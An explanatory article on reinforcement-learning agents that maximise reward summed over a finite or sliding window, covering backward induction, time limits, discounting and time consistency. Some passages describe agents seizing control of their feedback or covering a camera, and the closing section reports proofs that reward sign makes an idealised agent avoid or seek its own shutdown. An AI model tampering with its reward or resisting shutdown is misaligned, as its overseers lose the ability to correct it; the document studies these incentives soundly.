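# How agents that maximise summed feedback over a finite window behave

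## What a hedonic reward agent is

A hedonic reward agent is a system that receives a number at every step, positive for what counts as good and negative for what counts as bad, and chooses its actions to maximise the sum of these numbers over a limited period. The design comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with systems that improve by trial and error. "Agent" is a loose term here that covers backgammon programs, lift controllers and household robots.

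### A robot that cleans a floor

Suppose a robot cleans the floor of a flat in a series of time steps. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that these steps need not represent any particular amount of real time. At each step, the robot's *state* consists of its location, its remaining charge and how dirty the floor around it is. The robot then takes an *action*, such as moving forward, turning or wiping. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Wipe if the patch ahead is dirty, otherwise move on" is a policy, though it would work poorly near walls.

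After each action the robot receives *feedback*: +1 if its camera registers a clean patch, −1 if its bumper registers a collision, and 0 if neither happens or both do. The technical literature calls this number the reward, even when it is negative. The designer chooses what to score. *Reinforcement Learning*, the slides to Sutton and Barto's textbook, uses the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is whether its battery is high or low. It can search, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go home and recharge, and its reward is the number of cans it collects.

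The *window*, or horizon, is the stretch of steps whose feedback counts. If it is H steps long, the *return* is

G = r1 + r2 + ... + rH

where each r is the positive feedback of that step minus the negative feedback. An *episode* is one run of the task, say one morning's cleaning, after which the environment goes back to its starting condition and the count begins again. The window may cover the whole episode or only part of it.

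In this example, the length of the window affects where the robot should go. On the open floor, the robot needs one step to wipe a patch and another to see it clean, so its feedback runs 0, +1, 0, +1 and so on. To get under the dining table, it must first push past two chairs, at −1 each, but the floor there has only a film of dust, so every step after that cleans a patch and gives +1. The open floor gives a return of 3 over six steps and 5 over ten, while the table gives 2 and 6. The robot should therefore clean the open floor if it counts six steps and go under the table if it counts ten.

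The robot usually cannot know its return in advance, so it maximises the *expected* return, the average over what might happen. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines the value of a policy as the expected sum of rewards up to a horizon T. Suppose a dog lies under the table on half the mornings and cuts the ten-step return of that route from 6 to 2. The route's expected return is then 4, and the robot does better on the open floor.

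A plain sum over a finite window is only one way to add up feedback. Many systems use *discounting*, which gives later feedback less weight than earlier feedback, and others maximise the average per step over an endless run. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues define "cumulative sum" broadly enough to cover all of these. They examine a conjecture by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. They aimed to state exactly what goals must be like for the conjecture to hold. The hedonic reward agent's goal is a finite sum by construction, whether or not the conjecture holds.

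### The objective, the feedback and the return

The *designer's objective* is the outcome the robot's maker hopes for, which is clean floors and undamaged furniture for as long as the robot is in service. The feedback is the number that some mechanism computes at each step from the camera and the bumper. The return is the sum of the feedback over the window, and a high return does not guarantee a clean flat.

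The return can fail to match the objective for two reasons. First, the feedback may miss something the objective includes. Coffee that seeps under the sofa matters to the household, but if the camera never points there, the feedback doesn't change. Second, the return may sum the feedback over too short a window, even if the feedback is right at every step. This happens with the six-step robot that leaves the dust under the table, and a better camera would not help.

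In Barto's account, the mechanism that scores the robot, which he calls the critic, is inside the robot. It is separate from the reinforcement learning agent, which is only the component that learns from reward. He warns against picturing the feedback as something the world hands to the robot. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* likewise treats reward as a function of the agent's own history, its latest action and its latest observation, departing from the textbook convention in which the environment supplies a designated signal. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield observe that nothing in nature awards animals points for their actions as a video game does. An animal has only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and must work out their value for itself, a problem they call the "reward paradox". A machine escapes the paradox because a researcher writes the scoring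 rule by hand, but the rule still operates on what the machine registers, so our robot gets its point when a patch looks clean to it, even if the patch is dirty.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, gave the clearest formal statement of the separation between the designer's goal and the agent's. The designer has an objective reward function, which scores states of the world, and a rule for accumulating the scores, such as a sum over a finite horizon or a long-run average. The designer gives the agent an *internal* reward function and accumulation rule, either of which may differ from the designer's own. The agent's task is to maximise its expected internal return "regardless of how it came to be defined", and the designer judges its behaviour by the objective return. Sorg, Singh and Lewis note that most research implicitly assumes the two returns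 are the same.

Sorg and colleagues argue that a designer may have reason to give an agent a goal different from the designer's own, because real agents have limits and a different goal can make up for them. In their first experiment, a simulated bird forages on a three-by-three grid where walls separate three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's score is 1 per worm. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Food can be as many as eight steps away, so a bird that plans only three steps ahead often finds no feedback in any direction and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a second term to the bird's internal reward, a bonus for actions it had not recently taken from its current position, and searched for the best weighting of the two terms at each planning depth.

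The bonus made the bird search the corridors systematically. At intermediate planning depths, it ate far more worms than a bird that received only the designer's score, and in some cases it matched or beat such a bird planning two steps deeper. With no planning, both birds moved at random and the bonus made no difference. At depths of eight or more, the designer's score alone led to the best possible behaviour.

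A second experiment hid the worm until the bird stood on the same square. The bird could now plan without any limit of depth, but it had no memory of which corridors it had already checked. Converted into totals, the averages that Sorg and colleagues report come to this over 200,000 steps:

| Bird | Worms eaten, approximately |
|---|---|
| Maximises the designer's own score | 2 |
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
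| Maximises the best internal reward found | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 23,000 |

The best internal reward put a weight of 0.989 on the bonus and 0.147 on eating. So among the birds without a memory, the one that served the designer best was mostly maximising something the designer didn't care about. The bird with the designer's own goal did much worse than chance.

These worlds are tiny, and the experimenters could simulate the bird repeatedly until they found a reward that worked. The maker of a household robot could do this only as far as a simulator resembles real flats. Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that the benefit disappears as the agent's limits do. An agent with unlimited capacity would do best with the designer's goal, provided that the designer can write it down. This condition is hard to meet outside such experiments. Sorg and colleagues separated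 the two goals on purpose and could measure both exactly, but the maker of the cleaning robot cannot directly measure whether a home is in good order and has to rely on a camera and a bumper.

More recent work still uses the distinction to study failures. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), for instance, gives an agent an internal satiation signal and an action that increases the signal but does nothing for the task.

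### Why "hedonic"

People have described such machines in terms of pleasure and pain for as long as they have thought of building them. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a personal history of the field, traces the idea to a 1948 report in which Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system". When Turing's machine reached a configuration it had no instruction for, it would choose at random and make a tentative note of the choice. A pain stimulus would cancel all the tentative notes, and a pleasure stimulus would make them permanent. Decades earlier, the psychologist Edward Thorndike had proposed his law of effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. In the 1970s, the physiologist Harry Klopf suggested that single neurons are themselves hedonists, each working to maximise a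 local analogue of pleasure and minimise a local analogue of pain. Barto entered the field as a postdoctoral researcher to assess Klopf's hypothesis.

Psychologists contrast hedonic theories of motivation with drive theories. Drive theories, of which Clark Hull's was the most influential, hold that animals act to remove deficits such as hunger and thirst, and so return to equilibrium. Hedonic theories hold that animals seek pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones, with or without a deficit, which fits the observation that animals will eagerly eat food that meets no bodily need. Barto (2012) places reinforcement learning nearer to the hedonic side because it maximises reward rather than aiming for a balance. He contrasts searching for a particular website, which ends once you find it, with searching for the best-tasting wine, which in principle continues until you have tried them all.

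Hedonic theories in psychology use feelings to explain behaviour, but the standard theory of reinforcement learning, as Barto notes, doesn't mention feelings of pleasantness or unpleasantness. It doesn't need them, because the −1 for a bump lowers the total whether or not the robot experiences anything. Calling the agent hedonic describes the form of its objective, good moments minus bad ones, and doesn't settle whether it has experiences. Even writers who describe these systems in emotional terms distinguish feedback from happiness. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015), for example, an agent with steadily rising rewards can still be unhappy if it expects heavy losses later.

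### Planning for feedback and being shaped by it

Turing's machine followed a table of instructions that pleasure and pain altered, and it did not plan. It was very different from a machine that works out which actions will bring it the most pleasure, although both could use the same stimuli.

An agent that plans for feedback has a model of what each action leads to. It uses the model to predict the total feedback from each possible course of action, then takes the one with the highest total. The model lets the agent compare courses of action without carrying them out, as Barto (2019) explains. A system that has merely been shaped by feedback need not predict feedback at all. Past feedback has strengthened some of its tendencies and weakened others, and it acts on the tendencies that result. The simplest reinforcement learning agents work this way, and their policies correspond to the stimulus-response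 rules of animal psychology.

A planning robot and a robot with shaped habits can behave identically as long as nothing changes. Suppose the maker reverses the scoring overnight, so that a robot loses a point for every clean patch. A planning robot that has the new rule stops wiping on the first morning. A robot with shaped habits keeps wiping until enough negative feedback has broken the habit, or indefinitely if the maker has switched off its learning.

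Psychologists have run similar experiments on animals. In one by Mollenauer, published in 1971 and described by Barto (2012), rats learned while hungry to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter later tested them well fed, they ran more slowly at once, without first having to learn that food was now less rewarding. This behaviour is more flexible than a fixed habit would allow, but it doesn't prove that the rats were planning, because hunger might directly affect how vigorously an animal carries out a habit.

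Many artificial systems fall between these two types. They learn from experience to predict the return that follows each action, then choose the action with the highest predicted return. Such a system does select actions for the feedback it predicts, but without a model, its predictions are based on the scoring rule under which it learned. If the rule changes, the system can adjust its predictions only through new experience.

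The distinction limits what one can conclude from theory. Most mathematical results about reward-maximising agents concern the *optimal policy*, the one that makes the expected return as large as possible. Training produces a *learned policy*, and Barto acknowledges that in large problems training almost never reaches the optimum, and that nobody would know if it did. His 2019 history gives the example of TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro that learned backgammon by playing more than a million games against itself. The game has about 10^20 positions. TD-Gammon came close to the standard of the best human players because its learning concentrated on the positions that tend to arise in play. Its choices in rare positions may be far from optimal without much harm to its results.

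The same holds for the cleaning robot. A proof that the optimal policy would do something strange, such as cover the robot's camera, in an unusual situation applies to an agent that computes its best course of action from an accurate model. If the robot has only learned habits from ordinary mornings in people's flats, the proof doesn't show what it would do unless someone also shows that training leads to that behaviour. Researchers still dispute whether training on reward produces agents that seek reward at all.

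## How the agent chooses within a fixed or sliding window

An agent with an accurate model could find its optimal policy by adding up the feedback for every possible sequence of actions, but a choice between two actions at each of twenty steps already gives more than a million sequences. *Backward induction* avoids listing them all by starting at the end of the window. The agent works out the best action for each state with one step left, uses those results to work out the best action with two steps left, and continues until it reaches the present. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) traces the method to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies.

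### Working backwards from the close

Let V(n, s) be the largest expected return the agent can still collect from state s with n steps left. Nothing counts after the window closes, so V(0, s) = 0 for every state. For larger n, the finite-horizon *Bellman equation* gives

V(n, s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(n − 1, s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the feedback for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. For each action, the agent adds the immediate feedback to the average value of the states the action could lead to, then picks the action with the highest total. It doesn't have to search through the later steps again, because V(n − 1, s′) already assumes the best choices from then on. *CertRL* (2020) includes a proof, checked by the program Coq, that the values for n steps determine the values for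 n + 1 steps in this way.

Suppose an agent has two actions. "Take" pays 1. "Build" costs 1, is possible only once, and raises the feedback for every later take to 3. The cleaning robot would face this choice if it could give up a step and a point to fit a wider mop. Working backwards, the agent compares the following totals:

| Steps left | Take now, then act optimally | Build now, then take | Best action |
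|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | take |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 | either |
| 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 + 6 = 5 | build |
| 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 | −1 + 9 = 8 | build |

With n steps left, building first gives a total of −1 + 3(n − 1) = 3n − 4, and only taking gives n. These totals are equal at n = 2. With three or more steps left, the agent should build immediately, because each step of delay replaces a take worth 3 with one worth 1.

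The best action changes between rows of the table even though the agent's surroundings stay the same. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that over a finite horizon, the optimal decision rule usually varies with the time step. A policy that depends only on the surroundings is therefore not optimal in general. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) notes that making time part of the state restores a single unchanging rule, because "nothing built, three steps left" and "nothing built, one step left" then count as different states.

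### What stops near the end

Building is an investment, and the same reasoning applies with other numbers. If building gives feedback of −c and adds g to each later take, then with n steps left, including the current one, it is worth doing when (n − 1)g is greater than c + 1. The 1 is the take that the agent gives up. At the last step, (n − 1)g is zero however large g is, so no investment is worth making. Seizing control of the feedback is also an investment in this sense, and is worth doing only if enough steps remain.

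The agent stops doing upkeep for the same reason. Suppose the robot's dirty mop cleans one patch every two steps on average, while a rinsed mop cleans one patch per step, and rinsing takes a step. With n steps left, the robot cleans n − 1 patches if it rinses and an average of n/2 if it doesn't. It should rinse if it has three or more steps left. After that it should keep wiping with the dirty mop, because the sum excludes any problems the dirty mop causes the household after the window closes.

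Exploring is more useful when the agent has more steps left to use what it learns. Suppose the robot knows that the hall yields 0.5 per step. It has never entered the study, which has a one-in-five chance of yielding 1 at every step and otherwise yields nothing. One step in the study is enough to find out which. With n steps left, trying the study gives an expected total of 0.2n + 0.8 × 0.5(n − 1), or 0.6n − 0.4, compared with 0.5n for staying in the hall. The robot should therefore try the study with five or more steps left and stay in the hall with three or fewer, even though the study has the same chance of yielding 1 in both cases.

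Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied how the value of exploring declines as the end approaches. A multi-armed bandit is a set of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts. The Gittins index of an arm is the most a rational learner should be willing to pay per round to play it, if the learner can stop at any time. It equals the arm's estimated average payout plus a bonus for uncertainty. If the variance of the estimate is 1, Lattimore's upper bound puts the bonus at no more than about 2.8 with a thousand rounds left, 1.5 with ten, and 0 with one, so in the last round the learner plays the arm with the highest estimated average.

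Playing the arm with the highest index is only approximately optimal over a finite window. Lattimore gives counter-examples and points out that the rule is optimal in general only under geometric discounting, but he found it competitive with leading algorithms in simulation. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) compares the rule with the exact optimum on two arms, over windows of up to 70 rounds. *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications* (2008) offers a cruder schedule, in which the learner explores for the first half of the window and plays the arm with the highest expected reward for the second. There is a proven limit on how far this schedule can fall short of the optimum.

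The same calculation applies when an agent incurs a penalty for gathering evidence before it decides. In *CC-AOS* (2026), the agent compares the expected loss from deciding now with the penalty for one more observation plus the expected loss from continuing optimally. The rule explicitly takes the number of observations still available as an input.

These effects need not spread through the whole window. In the build example, the agent behaves the same with three steps left as with three thousand. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) sets out the general result, the *turnpike theorem*, for problems with finitely many states and actions. With discounting, there is a number K such that an agent with more than K steps left always chooses an action that would also be optimal over an infinite horizon. The approaching end can change what the agent should do only in the last K steps. *Time-ordered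 free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) describes the same division into a stationary phase and a non-stationary phase near the end.

K can be large. Piunovskiy's proof relies on the n-step values coming close enough to the infinite-horizon values to separate the best action from the next best. This takes more steps when the two actions are nearly tied or when the weights decline slowly.

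The theorem needs an extra condition for plain sums, because a plain sum can grow without limit as the window lengthens. Piunovskiy proves this case on the condition that the value of one additional step eventually becomes the same in every state. This holds in the build example, where each additional step is eventually worth 3 whether or not the agent has built yet. If the condition fails, the agent may never settle into a steady phase, however long the window.

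### Training with a time limit

Experimenters usually train agents in episodes of fixed length. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) examines how this affects the learner. It distinguishes tasks that end at the time limit from tasks that continue indefinitely, where the limit is only a convenience for training. The two kinds of task require different treatments, and the paper criticises standard practice for handling both incorrectly.

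If the task really ends, the agent needs to know how much time is left. A simple example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives −1 at every later step. In a ten-step episode, the agent should stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth. An agent that can't see the clock can't tell which step is the tenth, so its best policy is to stay in A for a total reward of 0.

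In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, an agent drives a car stuck in a queue and receives a reward of 1 for reaching an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 0.8 but causes a collision, which ends the episode, with probability 0.1. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, the agent should overtake, since 0.8 is greater than 0.5. With two steps left, staying first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking first succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the extra step makes the cautious action better. In the experiments, agents that were given the time remaining adapted to it in this way, while agents without it settled on various fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

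Lack of a clock also distorts learning. Many learners use *bootstrapping*: they update their estimate of a state's value towards the feedback they have just received plus their current estimate for the next state. At a true end there is no next state, so they use the feedback alone. A learner without a clock may pass through the same state early in one episode and at the time limit in another. It then includes the value of what follows in only the first update, and averages the two into an estimate that is wrong in both cases.

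Pardo and colleagues showed the consequences on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move reduced the total reward by 1, staying still left it unchanged, and the episode ended after three steps. The learner with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed where it was. The learner without one always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time, and lost reward on the wasted moves. If the agent always starts with three steps, it can follow the correct policy without a clock by moving only from squares within three steps of a goal. The learner without a clock failed to find this policy because its muddled estimates assigned value to squares too far from a goal to reach it in time.

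They also trained agents on 19 simulated control tasks using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with and without the remaining time as an input. Adding it significantly improved performance and stability, most clearly when the agents did not discount. In one task, a one-legged robot has to hop as far as possible within 300 steps. The robot that received the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This left it about to fall, but it was the right choice within the window because it gained distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish".

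A robot that is supposed to keep hopping goes wrong if its learner treats an artificial time limit as a true end. Pardo and colleagues fix this by continuing to bootstrap at the limit. The environment resets, but the last update still includes the estimated value of the state in which the episode was cut short. A hopper trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps kept going for at least a million steps, or about two hours. On the small grid, the corrected learner headed for the goal worth 50 even from squares more than three steps away.

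The correction also helped learners that store old experiences and train on them again. In a test on a different grid, a large store severely slowed learning without the correction, but the size of the store made almost no difference with it. The correction depends on reliable estimates of what happens after the limit, so the learner must have explored enough of the environment to make them.

Learners without a clock often do well anyway. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons: the time limit may be so long that the learner rarely reaches it, discounting may hide the confusion, or the learner may infer the time from something it observes, such as how far it has travelled.

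### A window that moves with the agent

A fixed-end window requires the designer to know when the agent will stop running. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats a known lifetime as the straightforward case, in which counting feedback until the end of that lifetime correctly maximises the expected total. The maker of a household robot may not know how long it will run. One alternative is a sliding window, in which the agent counts feedback over the next H steps, takes one action, and then counts over the next H steps from its new position.

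A sliding window removes the end-of-window effects. In the build example, an agent with a sliding window of three or more steps always has the same number of steps ahead of it, so it builds at once and then takes 3 at every step. However, the agent judges its plans over a different stretch of time at each step, so it may abandon a plan before carrying it out.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent with a sliding window never receives any positive feedback. At each step, the agent can stop or continue. Continuing gives feedback of 0. Stopping gives 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, but ends all further feedback. An agent with a two-step window continues at the first step because stopping at the second would give 2/3 instead of 1/2. At the second step, its window includes the 3/4, so it continues again.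 It does the same at every later step, always planning to stop at the next one.

A longer window doesn't help. With a window of a hundred steps, the agent always plans to stop at the hundredth, but the window moves forward with every step, so the agent never stops. An agent that looks only one step ahead would stop immediately and earn 1/2, so the most short-sighted agent does best in this case.

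If the agent's window has a fixed end at step 10, the agent plans at the first step to stop at step 10, for feedback of 10/11. This remains the best plan at every later step, so the agent stops at step 10.

*Geometric discounting* also avoids the trap. It multiplies the weight of feedback by a constant γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the values at the start of stopping at the first, second, third and fourth steps are 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so the agent plans to stop at the third. When it gets there, stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it stops as planned.

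### Which weightings keep plans stable

Lattimore and Hutter describe each such agent by the weight w(k, t) that it gives at step k to feedback at step t. They allow the whole set of weights to change as the agent gets older. Lattimore and Hutter define the first four of the five example weightings. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) include the last in their experiments in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*.

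| Weighting | Weight at step k on feedback at step t | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-end window | 1 until the closing step, then 0 | yes |
| Sliding window | 1 for the next H steps, counting the present one, then 0 | no |
| Geometric | γ^(t − k) | yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / (1 + κ(t − k)), with κ above 0 | no |
| Power | t^(−β), with β above 1 | yes |

An agent is time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the action it planned earlier is still best by the weights it uses when the time comes. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem gives the exact condition. The weights are time-consistent if and only if, for every step k, there is a number α(k) such that

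w(k, t) = α(k) × w(1, t) for every t from k onwards

As the agent moves forward, the weights on the remaining steps may all grow or shrink, but only by a common factor.

A common factor is enough because multiplying the value of every plan by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

Lattimore and Hutter show that a time-consistent agent must keep the ratio between any two weights constant. They construct an environment with a single choice, between feedback x at one future step and feedback y at a later one, and set x and y so that the agent values the two equally using its weights at step 1. If the ratio between the two weights has changed by step k, the agent now prefers one of the options. A small adjustment to x or y then produces a case in which the agent planned to choose one option but chooses the other. Applying the argument to successive pairs of steps shows that the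 weights the agent uses at step k are its step 1 weights multiplied by a single factor.

The fixed-end window passes this test with a factor of 1, since the weights before the close don't change. A two-step sliding window fails it. At step 1 it gives step 3 a weight of 0, but at step 2 it gives step 3 a weight of 1, and multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0. Hyperbolic weights also fail, though less abruptly. With κ = 1, the agent at step 1 gives step 2 one and a half times the weight of step 3, but at step 2 it gives step 2 twice the weight of step 3.

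Lattimore and Hutter mention a parallel in humans, many of whom prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

With geometric weights, discounting over a long interval equals discounting over its parts in turn. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) identifies this property as the reason that exponential discounting, the continuous form, keeps plans consistent. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent weighting that depends solely on how far away the feedback is. When weights depend only on that distance, moving forward one step shifts every weight along by one place. Time consistency requires this shift to equal multiplication by a constant, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before. The economist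 Robert Strotz had reached this result for such weightings in 1955.

Geometric discounting has no fixed last step, but Piunovskiy notes that one can read it as a window that closes at random. If γ = 0.9, the agent acts as though each step had a one-in-ten chance of being the last that counts. This chance never rises, so the agent never reaches a final stretch in which it stops investing and doing upkeep.

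But distant feedback still counts for very little. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ), which is ten steps for γ = 0.9, and observes that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. For instance, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Power discounting has no fixed horizon. Its weights depend on when feedback arrives rather than how long the agent must wait for it, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

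Lamont and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated agents that knew their environment exactly. At any step, an agent could take a small reward of 4, or forgo it for six consecutive steps to collect 1,000. Over 200 steps, the patient policy earned 33,000 and the impatient one 792. Agents with geometric weights always followed their plans. So did an agent with power weights, which started out impatient and became patient after about 100 steps. Agents with hyperbolic weights were inconsistent at only one of the eleven settings tested. There, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then pursue the large one. It put off the large reward in this way for all 200 steps and earned 792. Weights that permit inconsistency therefore do not necessarily produce it in a given environment, but when they do, the agent can lose nearly all the reward it could have earned.

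Lattimore and Hutter also showed that an agent's loss, measured with the weights it uses at its first step, cannot exceed a sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. For an agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9, ignores everything more than 50 steps ahead, and receives feedback between 0 and 1 at each step, this bound is about 1 per cent of the largest possible return. For a plain sliding window of 50 steps, the bound is larger than the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

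Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead use this kind of sliding window. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare among them, presumably because few games reward endless postponement. A designer who adopts a sliding window is relying on serious inconsistency being similarly rare in the agent's environment.

### Foreseeing one's own change of plan

The postponing agent fails partly because it wrongly predicts its own behaviour. Economists call such an agent naive, as opposed to a sophisticated agent, which correctly predicts its changes of mind. *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a Duke University lecture, credits this distinction to O'Donoghue and Rabin. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) illustrates it with two hyperbolic discounters walking to a vegetarian café. Alice, who is naive, takes a route past a doughnut shop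 and goes in when she gets close. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees the temptation and takes a different route.

Lattimore and Hutter treat the sophisticated agent's problem as a game in which a separate player chooses the action at each step, using that step's weights. The agent solves the game by backward induction, as before, but it predicts each later choice using the weights that will apply then. In their example, an agent can stop at once for a weighted total of 8, or continue. If it continues, its next choice brings the total to either 9 or 5, by the first step's weights, but the second step's weights favour the choice worth 5. A naive agent continues, expecting 9, but gets 5. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it stops and gets 8. If the agent could bind its later choice in advance, it would gain by giving up anything less than 1 point to do so.

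Foresight also helps the postponing agent, but only a little. If the agent with the two-step window knows it will stop at the next step, it should wait, because the next reward is higher. If it knows it will continue at the next step, it should stop now, since otherwise it will receive nothing within its window. Stopping and continuing must therefore alternate, so the only two stable policies are to stop at odd-numbered steps or to stop at even-numbered steps. The first earns 1/2 and the second 2/3.

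Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one stable policy exists under their assumptions. But there may be several with different returns, and the theory does not determine which one the agent should follow. They take this as a further reason to choose time-consistent weights from the start. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) makes the related point that an agent can be fully aware of its bias towards the present and still behave sub-optimally, because awareness corrects its predictions but does not remove the bias.

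Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, argue instead that foresight removes the problem of the moving horizon. They study investment, where sliding windows are common. Under the Basel II banking rules, for example, banks measure market risk over the next ten days and credit risk over the next year. Cohen and Elliott reason that an investor who considers tomorrow's decision must consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, one day beyond today's, and may as well adopt that horizon now. The same reasoning applies to each day after that, so the window extends into the distant future.

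The argument needs an assumption that Lattimore and Hutter don't make. To predict tomorrow's decision, an agent must know what tomorrow's window will contain, but it can know this without weighing feedback beyond today's window. Lattimore and Hutter's sophisticated agent does this, which is why it gets no further than 2/3.

In the postponement example, an agent that did adopt each later horizon would wait until step 100 if that were the final date, and receive 100/101. Without a final date it would have no best plan, because stopping one step later would always give slightly more.

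## What happens when positive and negative feedback are netted

To net good steps against bad ones, a designer has to decide what counts as zero. A cleaning robot could receive +1 for a clean patch and 0 for any other step, or 0 for a clean patch and −1 for any other step. A good step beats a bad one by 1 in both schemes, so the robot's best behaviour is the same unless it can affect how long the run lasts.

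### Moving the zero point

Suppose the designer adds a constant c to the feedback at every step. A run of T steps that used to return G now returns

G′ = G + cT

If every run has the same length, all the returns shift by the same amount and the agent's choices don't change. But if the agent can shorten or lengthen a run, cT varies with its actions and can change which course of action is best.

Take a robot with three options. It can finish its job in four steps, stall for ten, or quit after one.

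| Option | Steps | Original return | With 1 added per step | With 2 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 4 | 5 | 9 | −3 |
| Stall | 10 | 2 | 12 | −18 |
| Quit | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The robot should finish under the original feedback, stall if we add 1 to the feedback at each step, and quit if we subtract 2. If we add a constant c at each step, finishing stays best as long as c is between −5/3 and 1/2. Multiplying all the feedback by a positive number doesn't change which choice is best.

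Designers often have a good reason to give positive or negative feedback at every step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe tasks in which every step gives the same feedback. If it is positive, the agent's goal is to keep going as long as possible, and if it is negative, to reach an end as soon as possible. Negative feedback at each step will push a robot to finish its job quickly, but it also favours any other way of ending early, including falling down the stairs.

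One remedy is to count the same number of steps whatever the agent does. If the window is ten steps long and the designer adds c to every step, including those left unused when a run ends early, every return rises by 10c and finishing is still best.

### What an ended run is worth

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show what can happen when nobody sets that value. They study AIXI, a mathematically defined, ideally intelligent agent that is impossible to compute, and AIμ, a related agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. In AIXI's model of the world, the probabilities of all possible next observations can sum to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. For example, if an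 action can lead to only two observations, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, it kills the agent with probability 0.1.

No feedback follows death, so death contributes nothing to the expected return. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with this kind of model behaves exactly like one that expects death to be a permanent state with feedback of 0 at every step, even though the model itself assigns no feedback value to death.

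They then prove two theorems about AIμ:

- If feedback is never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- If feedback is always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Both proofs compare the fatal action, which is worth 0, with the alternatives. For the first theorem, Martin and colleagues assume that at least one action has a nonzero value. Since no feedback is negative, that action is worth more than 0, so the agent prefers it to dying. For the second, every action that keeps the agent alive is worth less than 0. Subtracting 1 from feedback that ranges from 0 to 1 can therefore turn an agent that preserves itself into one that seeks death.

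The theorems don't cover feedback of mixed sign, but the same comparison applies. If ending counts as zero, an agent that can end the run should do so whenever the best return it can still expect is negative. For example, if a flat is so cluttered that bumps outnumber clean patches on every route, a cleaning robot that can reach its off switch should press it.

The designer can change this by adding an explicit death state to the agent's model and choosing its feedback. If the designer then shifts all feedback by the same amount, including the death state's, the agent's choices stay the same. When feedback ranges from −1 to 0, a death state that gives −1 at every later step is at least as bad as anything that could happen to a living agent, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek it.

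Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the zero point as a "tripwire". An agent with negative feedback would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of continuing to improve its own intelligence. Nobody would have to specify or enforce a forbidden condition. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that designing a fairly safe way for it to destroy itself would be a significant challenge.

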